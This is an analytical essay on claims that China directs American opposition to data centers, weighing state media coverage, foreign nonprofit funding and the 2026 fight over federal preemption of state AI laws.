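Muse had explained his reasoning on April 24, five days before the panel, in *China's Two-Front War on American AI* (2026). He argues that China is attacking American AI by stealing it and by obstructing the data centers it needs. As evidence of theft, he cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude, and the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage.

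He admits that he has nothing comparable on data centers. He writes that there is "no smoking-gun document" in which a Chinese official tells an American environmental group to oppose a substation, that most of the activists at county meetings are sincere, and that his evidence does not prove "a chain of command from Beijing to a Pennsylvania farmers' coalition". His case rests on overlapping interests. China would gain from a slower American buildout, which a well-organised movement also wants, and American agencies have documented how China tries to influence local politics. He concludes that a reasonable counterintelligence policy "does not require certainty of direction to act on convergence of interest".

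This inference from shared aims is the argument from convergence. Muse mostly makes the cautious version, that the country should act as if Beijing were behind the movement, though he also hints that it is. He asks how activists came by claims about water and electricity that are, in his view, "so consistently wrong" in ways that help China. But people who fight a building project tend to exaggerate its harms whoever stands to gain, and his own case on electricity rests partly on AI companies' pledge to pay for new generation in the future. People can also have grievances that don't come from Beijing. One reader commented under the essay that the local electricity price had risen from 12 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour because of a planned Amazon site, though Amazon may not have been to blame.

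In *Follow the Money*, another essay from spring 2026, Muse finds the movement's speed suspicious. The Sanders bill came 107 days after a coalition's letter asked Congress for a moratorium, a pace he thinks may be "too efficient" for a grassroots movement. He leaves open whether the convergence is "coincidental or coordinated". Most of the essay is about foreign donors, whose records need separate examination.

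Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at any evidence, an investigator gives a 10 percent chance that Beijing directs the movement. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence such as convergence should change that estimate only if Beijing's direction would make it more or less likely. A campaign run from Beijing might move from a letter to a bill in 107 days, but so might an ordinary American campaign that had found a willing senator. If the two are equally likely to do so, the estimate stays at 10 percent, and ten more facts of the same kind wouldn't change it.

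A record of payment from Beijing for the campaign is very different. Say there is a 30 percent chance that investigators would find one if Beijing were directing the movement, since competent agents hide their payments, and a 1 percent chance that they would seem to find one if it were not, through a forgery or a misunderstanding. The revised probability is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77.

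The table adds two further cases, all starting from 10 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of it if Beijing directs the movement | Chance of it if not | Revised probability of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact equally likely either way | the same | the same | 10% |
| Aims that match Beijing's interests, if half of comparable movements have such aims anyway | 1.00 | 0.50 | 18% |
| A record of payment | 0.30 | 0.01 | 77% |
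| A search that finds no record | 0.70 | 0.99 | 7% |

The second row shows the most support that convergence seems likely to give Muse. A match is some evidence, because Beijing would be unlikely to pay for a movement that worked against it, but many American movements would help China in some way if they succeeded. American chipmakers that lobby for looser export controls also want what Beijing wants, and few people conclude that Beijing runs them. The last row favors Muse, because failing to find a payment lowers the probability only from 10 to 7 percent. People who say that this failure settles the matter are therefore also wrong.

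The starting figure matters a lot, and 10 percent may be too high. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think foreign influence was seeding the campaign against data centers. They thought Chinese media were more likely exploiting existing divisions, which would be amplification. A payment record would also raise the probability only for the group that took the money, and would be weak evidence about a homeowners' association in another state.

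### Acting before there is proof

The best defense of Muse's position is that counterintelligence can't wait for proof. A competent foreign service leaves few records, and its operation may already have succeeded by the time a bank transfer surfaces. Courts need proof because they punish people, but an agency trying to prevent harm has to act on suspicion, and a 10 percent suspicion is substantial if the stakes are as high as Muse believes.

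This reasoning holds only if the downsides of acting are smaller than the expected benefit. Suppose a response would prevent 100 units of harm if Beijing were directing the movement and would achieve nothing otherwise. If there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing is directing it, the expected benefit is 10 units, so the response is worthwhile if its downsides amount to 5 units but not if they amount to 50. Opening an inquiry or requiring nonprofits to disclose foreign donors might well meet that test, and disclosure would also produce evidence that could change the probability substantially. Even these measures have downsides, though, if officials choose their targets by political opinion.

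The April 24 essay mostly stays within these limits. In it, Muse asked for four things: criminal and export-control enforcement against the copying of American models, local officials who treat decisions about data center sites as matters of national security, better explanations from technology companies about water and electricity, and disclosure of the money behind nonprofit campaigns. He did not ask for preemption, but about a week later he called it a necessity. The argument for acting on suspicion supports preemption much less well, because preemption would take away every state's power to make certain laws and wouldn't stop a foreign operation, which could turn to lobbying Congress.

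Some people who worry about Chinese influence want to rely on the states to counter it. Michael Lucci, whose group State Armor works with governors, attorneys general and legislatures, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that infiltration had spread throughout American civil society. His group's approach is to "leverage state powers against malicious influence operations". One could support that and still want Congress to preempt state AI laws, since the two concern different powers, but worrying about Chinese influence doesn't automatically mean wanting to take power from the states.

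Muse could also drop the suggestion of Chinese involvement. If state laws slow American AI enough to matter, that is a reason for preemption no matter who lobbied for those laws. He would then have to show with evidence on costs that the laws do slow it that much, as any other supporter of preemption must.

### The fight over preemption

Congress came closest to preemption in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from making their own AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, which the Future of Life Institute called "huge news". By Muse's reasoning, nearly every Republican senator was also serving Beijing's interests by voting to leave states free to regulate AI.

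By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

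The order achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission missed their March deadlines, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom recounted in June for the Washington Legal Foundation. The order's main success was in Colorado. Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's AI law, the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the court halted enforcement within days. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court ruled on the suits. Jung, who favors federal oversight, still thought lawsuits were not enough to curb state AI laws, because each suit challenges a single law and the challenger has to show that it is unconstitutional.

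When Muse wrote, the Colorado case was under way and the White House had already asked Congress to preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens" on AI. The White House framework, published on March 20, argued that states should not regulate AI development because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications". Just Security answered that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, not reasons why states can't, and that the framework offered very little federal regulation in exchange for the state laws it would remove. Muse added the claim that the people lobbying for state laws were part of the security threat.

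Congress moved towards narrower proposals in the months that followed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft released on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state rules aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years, and states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed even this draft, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic, itself a leading AI developer, argued that courts should read the preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor.

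In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would give Muse the preemption he wants, but it would also create a federal power that could constrain AI companies more than most state laws do.

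As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no preemption statute. The Federal Trade Commission proposed in July to declare that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's original one where the two conflict, but EPIC disputes its authority to do so. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The leading House bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants to change the bill. Under the "floor preemption" she proposed on November 19, federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, so the strictest, which presumably worry Muse most, would survive.

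## Chinese state media coverage of American data centers

Muse admitted that he had no document connecting Beijing to the people who oppose data centers at county meetings. Other critics pointed to the unfavorable stories about American data centers that Chinese state media had been running since at least October 2025. The three stories that critics cite most relied heavily on American reporting, and none seems to have included a call for Americans to stop building data centers.

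### How the accusation spread

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made an early version of the charge at a telecommunications industry summit on March 4, 2026. He thought China and Russia might be feeding the American press misinformation about data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S* (2026). "You use our system of free press and freedom of information to influence people," he said, but added that he was not sure this was happening. His example was a group in a county next to his district, whose 27-year-old leader, he said, had riled people up with things she had heard "offhand". He is not reported to have offered any link between her and China.

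In the last days of April, just before the Sanders panel, the conservative Washington Free Beacon published *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*. It cited a CGTN video, a China Daily article and a Global Times piece, along with items from RT in Russia and Fars in Iran. The Free Beacon took them as a sign that Beijing and Moscow wanted to impede American AI. It wrote that the campaign "appears to have made inroads" with Sanders, but gave no evidence that he had seen any of the coverage.

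Nathan Leamer used the same items in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner on May 1. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group with links to technology executives. He wrote that "Beijing is telling its citizens to build, telling ours to stop". This is a strong promotion claim, because it is true only if Chinese outlets told Americans to stop.

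Later accusations relied on mostly the same three Chinese items for their evidence about state media. The head of the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, cited the Free Beacon article when he accused Beijing of trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". The Bitcoin Policy Institute's May report used the same set of state media items, as Domino Theory pointed out. In June, Guthrie and two colleagues cited the institute in a letter to the administration, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans claim anti data center movement is a Chinese psy op*. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo 2026) reported that committee Republicans were by then claiming "strong evidence" of Chinese influence.

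### CGTN, October 2025

CGTN's narrator, apparently an AI-generated voice, blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a "major spike in energy prices", particularly on the West Coast and in the Mid-Atlantic and New England. The narrator also mentioned America's older grid and the cost of rebuilding it. The Washington Free Beacon quoted that qualification, but Leamer and the Bitcoin Policy Institute omitted it.

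The claim holds up best for the Mid-Atlantic. In the same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the projected price of future power capacity in America's largest grid had risen more than 1,000 percent in two years, largely because of AI. (Capacity prices are what power plants earn for promising to be available later, and customers eventually pay them.)

CGTN's explanation is weaker for the West Coast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found in October 2025 that wildfire prevention and liability insurance were major causes of rising electricity prices in California, according to Newsio's *AI data center frenzy is pushing up your electric bill* (2025). After inflation, prices rose in 17 states between 2019 and 2024, especially on the West Coast and in the Northeast, and fell in 31. CGTN therefore named roughly the right regions but left out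 an important cause. Canary Media reported that the laboratory also found large new customers had helped lower retail prices by sharing the cost of maintaining the grid, although businesses tend to benefit more than households.

Many Americans gave the same simplified explanation as CGTN, that data centers were raising electricity prices. By October 1, Bloomberg had found places near data centers where power cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). On October 29, PBS introduced Yang's (2025) *How data center power demand could lower electricity prices* by calling the data center explanation "conventional wisdom" and then questioning it. CGTN gave its viewers the conventional explanation a month later, when Mphuthing (2025), in *AI data center boom drives U.S. electricity costs higher*, said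 data centers were a large part of why heating an American home cost more.

### China Daily, March 2026

*AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing* (Lin, 2026), published in China Daily, is ordinary economic reporting from New York with a misleading opening. It begins with a story from a local television station about a brewery owner in Saratoga Springs whose electricity bill had doubled in a month. Lin doesn't show that data centers contributed to the increase. A cold winter is a more likely reason for such a sudden change, and Lin's main evidence of a power shortage comes from PJM, a grid operator whose territory does not include New York.

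The rest is better supported. Lin cited federal figures showing that electricity prices had risen 6.3 percent in a year, while overall prices rose 2.4 percent. PJM had announced that its latest auction fell 6,623 megawatts short of what it needed for reliable supply, and one of its executives blamed data center demand. Aaron Pacitti, an economist at Siena University, called data centers and AI "one of the main drivers" of the price increase, but expected only a "modest headwind to growth". The International Energy Agency later gave some support to the emphasis on demand, finding that data centers accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*).

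The Free Beacon made the article sound more focused on data centers than it was. Lin had written that electricity prices were becoming "a new source of economic strain", particularly after a cold winter had raised heating demand and tightened gas markets. The Free Beacon ended the quotation before the mention of the winter and joined it to a phrase from two paragraphs later about "surging power demand from data centers". Lin did call data centers "one key factor", but the combined quotation left out the other causes. Lin never mentioned the moratorium bill or suggested blocking data centers.

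### Global Times, April 2026

The Global Times item was probably a version of an editorial that its Chinese edition, Huanqiu, published on April 2. Chinascope's *Huanqiu Editorial* summarizes the editorial as arguing that American data centers are struggling because they depend on Chinese electrical equipment, which is very close to the argument the Bitcoin Policy Institute describes. The editors took their main fact from Bloomberg, which had reported the day before that nearly half of the American data centers planned for 2026 might be delayed or canceled.

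That figure was probably much too high. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced it to an estimate that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. They wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that most of the supposedly delayed projects were early announcements that had never been likely to open that year. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, so they had a reason to disparage this one. But they also gave examples of real delays, and said that their own forecast for the sites big technology companies build for themselves had moved only about 1 percent in six months. Several Western technology sites had exaggerated Bloomberg's report further, so Global Times's coverage was not unusual.

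The editorial is the weakest of the three as evidence of a campaign against data centers. It criticized American tariffs and trade restrictions and called for more cooperation. Following that advice would let more Chinese transformers, switchgear and batteries into the United States, which could speed up data center construction. China sells this equipment and could lose sales if Americans stopped building data centers.

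In these three cases, the information mostly went from American sources to Chinese outlets, whereas Guthrie had worried that China was planting stories in the American press.

Nobody making the accusation gave an audience figure for any of the items. China Daily distributes its newspaper openly in the United States, and copies go to the Justice Department under FARA. The department received the April 10 edition (China Daily, 2025) on April 11. Such filings help to identify a publisher but do not show how many people read it. Without view counts or circulation figures, it is impossible to say even roughly how many Americans the coverage reached, or whether they included people who vote on data centers.

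### The asymmetry argument

The critics' best argument is that Chinese state media criticise American data centers while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," the Bitcoin Policy Institute wrote. Owen (2026) made the same argument in September in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

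According to Leamer, local governments cut electricity bills by up to 50 percent for AI data centers that use Chinese chips, so the subsidy is narrower than that wording suggests. One of its purposes seems to be to get companies to buy those chips. Beijing also needs buyers for its surplus clean energy equipment. After its exports caused friction abroad, it called for data centers at home to use clean energy, according to the Carnegie Endowment. China would therefore have reasons to support data centers even without American opposition to them.

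China also treats data centers as potentially harmful at home. Its energy plans set mandatory limits on the energy that computing infrastructure can use, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*. The authorities also require data center hubs in western China to run on 80 percent green energy, according to Semafor's *AI buildout reshapes global energy grids*. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, reported that electricity use by internet data services grew 44 percent in a year. A government can want more data centers and still worry about their power use, as many American governors do.

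Beijing clearly considers computing capacity worth subsidizing, so its outlets are unlikely to be warning Americans out of concern for their electricity bills. They may hope to slow construction. They may just as easily want to show that America is badly run and China is not, which is routine for state media and requires no plan for American data centers. The subsidy is consistent with both motives, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

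The outlets' recommendations are a better guide, and the clearest example came after the midterms. Global Times' *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026) described likely new restrictions on American data centers as a bottleneck and suggested that American companies could in theory build in China instead. It put the cost there at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, against $8 million to $12 million in the United States, and said a 100-megawatt project would take about a year to build in China and more than three in the United States. It admitted that the idea was "far from reality" and blamed American export controls. The article is a boast and a pitch for business, but it also shows that the editors see China gaining from American obstacles, which slightly supports the claim that China benefits.

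Leamer went much further on that point, writing that every server farm Americans don't build "is one China gets to build first". An American pause could well narrow the American lead, but China can build data centers whether or not Americans do, so canceling an American site does not add a Chinese one.

### Sacks, Linvill and the later coverage

*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, who studies technology relations between the two countries, as saying that Chinese outlets usually pick up "narratives that are already underway in the US" and were probably "riding that wave" in this case too. Her view is supported by evidence that local opposition began before the CGTN video of October 2025. By that month, officials had rejected or developers had withdrawn several data center proposals around Richmond, Virginia. Leamer himself cites $64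 billion in projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed over a two-year period that began well before the video.

Darren Linvill, who co-leads a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns online, had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort. "We haven't found much," he said in June in an NPR story that Michigan Public carried as *The theory taking the rich by storm*. He thought Chinese state media was much more focused on promoting China's own data centers, because Beijing cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbors. He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but saw no need for it to when real people already held these opinions. However, OpenAI reported a hidden Chinese campaign on the subject that week, though it found little sign of impact.

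Linvill's description fits Global Times well. In March the paper distributed *The end of AI is electricity* (2026), which praised China's advantage in power, through a press-release service. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in September, covered a tour of a new Chinese supercluster and presented electricity as a US weakness in the AI race. Linvill's description fits Lin's article less well, since she wrote about American bills and made no comparison with China.

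It also leaves out a good deal of coverage published after the accusations, when Chinese outlets began reporting on the opposition itself. *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covered a ban in Monterey Park, California, and a one-year moratorium in Seattle, drawing on Axios, Gallup, Pew and Goldman Sachs. China Daily ran *AI data centers face growing backlash in US* (2026) six days later. In September, Xinhua's *Why Americans are pushing back against AI data centers* (2026) relied on the Wall Street Journal and other American media, and included the industry's reply that it was not solely to blame for higher bills.

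News of a successful ban might encourage people elsewhere to try one, so this coverage is somewhat closer to promotion than the items the critics cited. Tang (2026) came closest to taking a side. In *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?*, published in China's Science and Technology Daily, Tang called China a "convenient scapegoat" and told American politicians and technology companies to address the public's "legitimate concerns". But Chinese outlets also cover the opposition for Chinese readers, who have no say in American zoning. In late November the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) published *当美国民众在抗议数据中心建设浪潮时，他们在抗议些什么*, a Chinese-language article about what Americans are protesting, including noise, power prices and water use.

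State media coverage supports a weak form of the claim that Beijing promotes opposition to American data centers. Chinese state outlets have openly and repeatedly amplified Americans' grievances about them, but the Chinese items that critics cite do not ask for a moratorium. The coverage is not evidence that Beijing directs the opposition, because its control of CGTN does not show that it controls or pays a campaigner in Kentucky.

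## The claim that foreign money pays for data center opposition

A record of payment would be much stronger evidence than a CGTN video, and critics were looking for one before the Sanders panel. In April 2026 the American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, reported that foreign donors had given more than $39 million to American groups opposing data centers. On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute presented the fullest version of the claim that foreign money is behind the opposition, combining the $39 million figure with the state media items and the spending of an American businessman in Shanghai.

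Foreign money does exist, but nobody has connected any of it to both China and opposition to data centers. The donor with known ties to China funded groups that have done little about data centers, and the foreign donors whose grantees do campaign against them are European.

Before he worked for Bessent, Sam Lyman, the report's author, directed public policy at Riot Platforms, which the institute describes as a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. The campaign he criticises also targets cryptocurrency. Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a December letter signed by more than 230 groups, including the National Coalition Against Cryptomining, asked Congress to stop new data centers and blamed their spread on AI and the "crypto boom". Most of Lyman's figures come from tax filings or other people's research, but his background is a reason to check what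 he infers from them.

His claim is also weaker at the end of the report than at the beginning. He opens by calling the Sanders panel "the culmination" of three streams of influence: state media, the businessman's nonprofits and foreign billionaires. In the conclusion, he leaves it to "FARA enforcement, the IRS, and the intelligence community" to determine whether the three formally work together. He adds that their convergence on one policy "is already documented", as Muse had argued in April.

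Some readers missed the concession. EnergyNow (2026) said in June that the report had traced Chinese money that passed through "various Open Society NGOs" and helped fund the panel. Lyman does not mention the Open Society foundations or say that anyone paid for the event.

### The Singham network

Neville Roy Singham is an American citizen who lives in Shanghai, calls himself a socialist and used to consult for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Singham network is the set of American nonprofits and media outlets that he funds. Entities under his control gave about $278 million to six nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review of tax filings that Lyman cites, although Fox News itself put the total at $285 million when it covered his report. The six include

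- CodePink, an antiwar group that Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded;
- Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute;
- the People's Forum and BreakThrough News, both under congressional inquiry.

Singham has closer ties to China than anyone else in the report. In August 2023 the New York Times traced his funding across four continents and found that his groups shared staff and office space, reposted one another's articles and took positions close to the Chinese government's. That is good evidence that the network promotes Beijing's views, but it doesn't show where the money comes from. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's interactive summary of its findings, reports that Singham sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017. Even after taxes and other shareholders' portions, he could probably have paid for much or all of his giving himself.

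Lyman's only evidence that Beijing supplied any of the money comes from India. In May 2024, the Delhi police filed charges in a case about NewsClick, an Indian news site in the network, and alleged that "the Chinese government" was the "ultimate paymaster". Later in the report, Lyman writes that the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, but he cites no court that found this.

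He says the network has spent nearly five years producing content against American AI infrastructure, AI labs and export controls. Nearly all of his examples from before 2026 are about export controls. Tricontinental, an American nonprofit, criticised American "choke-point" tactics on semiconductors in November 2021. In April 2023 it opened a newsletter with an attack on the controls that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had made six months earlier. But that official Chinese argument was for letting China buy chips, and the moratorium bill would restrict those sales further.

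The earliest item on data centers that Lyman cites from the network is a January 2026 CodePink article, which attacked Meta's projects in Louisiana and Wyoming and tied the fight to "the new Cold War on China". It appeared about seven weeks after the coalition letter and well after residents had begun blocking projects in Virginia. Lyman also notes that on March 27 Tricontinental published a piece on chip restrictions and its sister outlet Peoples Dispatch published one on the use of AI in the war on Iran. He calls same-day publication "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation". The outlets may well coordinate, as the Times reported, but two articles on different subjects are weak evidence of it, and neither seems to have been about data centers.

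CodePink is the only group whose dependence on a donor Lyman can quantify. Singham's organisations have supplied about a quarter of its budget. A group could find it hard to lose that much, so Singham probably has some influence over CodePink. CodePink's own influence over data centers looks much smaller. Neither CodePink nor Tricontinental signed the coalition letter. According to Fox News, an Instagram video CodePink posted in May against a proposed data center in Utah had 356 likes by the following afternoon.

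CodePink denies being a mouthpiece for Beijing and called the claim "false and defamatory". Halper reported in the Washington Post article *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* that the group's spokeswoman, Melissa Garriga, was puzzled that anyone had singled it out, since data centers are not among its main concerns. An accused group would say that in any case, but the critics' own evidence supports her, because it consists of only a couple of articles and a video.

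### European foundations and the $39 million

The larger sums in Lyman's report come from Europe. The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss has moved roughly $700 million into American nonprofits through the Wyss Foundation and a sister fund. The Oak Foundation, which the British businessman Alan Parker founded and runs from Geneva, gave more than $750 million to over 150 American groups in the decade through 2024. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates, but they can fund nonprofits that campaign on policy.

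Lyman presents no evidence that either man takes money or instructions from China. He comes closest with Oak. Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found in 2019 that Oak had made grants to environmental groups working to cut emissions from China's Belt and Road construction program. One of the groups is based in Beijing and has trained Chinese officials. Lyman calls these "direct policy and financial ties" to China, but the money went from Oak to the Beijing group. He also mentions that Parker collected about $840 million when LVMH, the French luxury group, took over a Hong Kong duty-free company in 1997.

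A person could still object to European billionaires paying for American political campaigns. Michael Lucci of State Armor separated that complaint from the one about China when he told The Center Square that some interference comes from China and Russia and some from "wrong-headed European leftists". A writer who adds up the European money and then talks about Beijing confuses the two.

The $39 million that the American Energy Institute counted is also European money, from donors in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark. The total includes everything these donors gave to 12 groups that oppose data centers, whatever the grants were for. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* breaks the total down by recipient and describes the recipients as signatories of the coalition letter, but the names on the letter contradict that description.

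| Recipient | Foreign grants, rounded | On the coalition letter? |
|---|---|---|
| 350.org | $9.6 million | No, but eight local 350 groups are |
| Indivisible Project | $7.5 million | No, but Indivisible Scarsdale is |
| Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives (GAIA) | $6.4 million | Yes |
| Oil Change International | $5.9 million | Yes |
| Americans for Financial Reform | $4.4 million | Yes |
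| John Muir Project | $2.2 million | Yes |
| Sierra Club | $2.1 million | No |
| New York Communities for Change | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Friends of the Earth | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Extinction Rebellion | $0.2 million | Only its Portland, Oregon, chapter |
| Greenpeace USA | $0.05 million | Yes |

So about half the money went to national organisations that did not sign the letter. Lyman makes the same mistake about 350.org. Comparing the list of grants with the letter would have revealed the error. These groups are still part of the movement. The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* reports, for example, that local Sierra Club chapters coach residents to fight zoning changes.

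Lyman also writes that foreign charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy and that "a significant portion" now goes to the organisations leading the campaign against data centers. If the $39 million is that portion, it is about 2 percent of the total, although the two figures may not cover the same donors and years. The $39 million also includes whatever the groups spent on forests, incinerators and banks.

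Money is fungible, so supporters of the claim can fairly argue that a grant for forests lets a group spend more of its other income on data centers. But that doesn't justify counting the whole grant as data center money. A hypothetical group might have a budget of $10 million, get a fifth of it from foreign donors, and spend 5 percent of it on data centers. If each dollar is counted as equally foreign, $100,000 of foreign money goes to data centers, not $2 million. The real percentages are unknown, because neither institute gives them. Halper found that the groups typically spend "a fraction of their resources" on the issue.

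Jason Isaac, who runs the American Energy Institute, told The Center Square that the groups now attacking AI infrastructure are the same ones that "have long opposed American energy development". He meant this as an accusation, but it also suggests an ordinary motive for their opposition. Frack Action, Stop the Algonquin Pipeline Expansion and a residents' group opposing a gas compressor station in Massachusetts all signed the coalition letter. The signatories complained that fossil fuels generate 56 percent of the electricity data centers use. People who have fought gas pipelines for years have their own reason to oppose a large new customer for gas, with or without a Swiss donor.

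### From a Wyss grant to the Sanders bill

Lyman says that the "cleanest single chain in the public record" runs from Wyss "almost directly" to the moratorium bill. It has four steps.

1. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation gives $1,255,000 to the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund.
2. On December 8, 2025 the fund's sister organisation, Americans for Financial Reform, signs the coalition letter.
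3. The letter asks Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers.
4. On March 25, 2026, 107 days later, Sanders introduces his bill.

All four things happened. For the chain to mean anything, each would also have to have helped cause the next.

Americans for Financial Reform mainly campaigns for tighter regulation of banks and other financial companies. It received the grant at least eleven months before it signed the letter. The Washington Free Beacon's figures show that Wyss had given it about $4.4 million altogether, so the 2024 grant was apparently part of a longer relationship. A Wyss Foundation spokesperson told Fox News that its grants were for "completely unrelated issues", and a statement to Halper said that the foundation does not fund opposition to data centers. Lyman gives neither the grant's stated purpose nor the recipient's budget, so readers can't tell whether the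 group depended on Wyss's money or whether Wyss cared about its position on data centers. Signing a letter also costs almost nothing, so the group could have done it without the grant.

The letter did not depend on this one group either. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins Nationwide Push Demanding Congress Pass a Moratorium* (2025) says that AFR joined an effort "led by Food & Water Watch", an environmental organisation for which Lyman names no foreign donor. Seven of the national and state groups in the table signed the letter, which would still have had more than 220 signatories without them. Many of those remaining are tiny, including 100 Grannies, in Iowa, and an acupuncture business in Florida.

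The last step is the most plausible, since a letter from 230 groups might well encourage a sympathetic senator. Lyman points to the 107 days between the letter and the bill, and says the letter's demands "track closely" with the bill's third section. According to The Daily Wire, Sanders called for a moratorium shortly after the letter went out, which is better evidence of influence than the date of the bill.

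The texts are less alike than Lyman suggests. The letter's signatories demanded only a moratorium until Congress passed adequate regulations, citing electricity prices, water, climate and jobs. The bill as introduced in the Senate raises most of the same concerns, but it also calls for federal approval of AI products, union labor, a local veto and an end to subsidies, none of which the letter mentions. Its findings quote Hinton on the chance that AI wipes out humanity and cite the call for a ban on superintelligence. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so Sanders' staff must have drawn on other sources for a large part of the bill.

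Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders' 2016 presidential campaign, also signed the letter. If the letter did influence him, that group was a closer contact than the financial reform group.

### The Party for Socialism and Liberation

Lyman's May report also credits foreign money with local results. Under a heading about the "trickle-down impact" of foreign funding, he lists at least 54 moratoriums in towns and counties. His evidence is two campaign handbooks by American nonprofits, the AI Now Institute and MediaJustice. He writes that the handbooks suit "exactly the kind of" local group that a fund with some foreign money supports. He doesn't name any local group that both took the money and used a handbook.

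The second part of his investigation, published on June 29, was more specific about local campaigns and focused on the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party whose presidential ticket won 167,772 votes in 2024. The institute calls the party Singham's "political arm" in the summary reproduced in Feedbagel's *Foreign-Linked Political Group Campaigns Against American AI Data Centers Across 14 States* (2026). Lyman found PSL chapters in 21 campaigns across 14 states. By his count, 14 campaigns succeeded, five were still active and two failed, and the successful ones delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of investment.

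Some of these cases are convincing. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party's Washington-area chapter trained residents to canvass against a $5 billion project on the site of a former mall. Its petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused data center permits, and in July 2026 the county approved a two-year moratorium. WAMU, the local public radio station, reported that "this socialist party is leading the fight". In Charlotte, North Carolina, party members went door to door and packed the hearing at which the city council voted 11 to 0 for a 150-day pause. These are the best examples in either report of an allegedly China-linked group affecting a decision. People who say the accusation is only about articles and videos overlook them.

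The party mattered less in many of the other campaigns, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute's own entries show.

- In Franklin Township, Indiana, where Google withdrew a $1 billion proposal, a residents' group led and the party "amplified".
- In Monterey Park, California, where about 86 percent of voters approved a permanent ban, the party's Los Angeles chapter was one of six partners in the coalition.
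- In Cleveland, the mayor's office refused a permit because the project had failed a zoning review. The party posted "WE WON".
- In Tucson, Arizona, the city council rejected a $3.6 billion project, which then moved to land outside the city. Lyman still counts its full value in his total.

More than half of the $23.6 billion comes from one proposal, a $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin. The party worked there alongside the local group No Data Center in DeForest, and a news outlet's investigation of the project's secrecy agreements also hurt the project. For ten of the 21 campaigns, the only sources the institute cites for the party's role are the party, the institute itself or both. A small party has an incentive to exaggerate its part in a popular victory, as does a researcher who wants to show that the party is dangerous.

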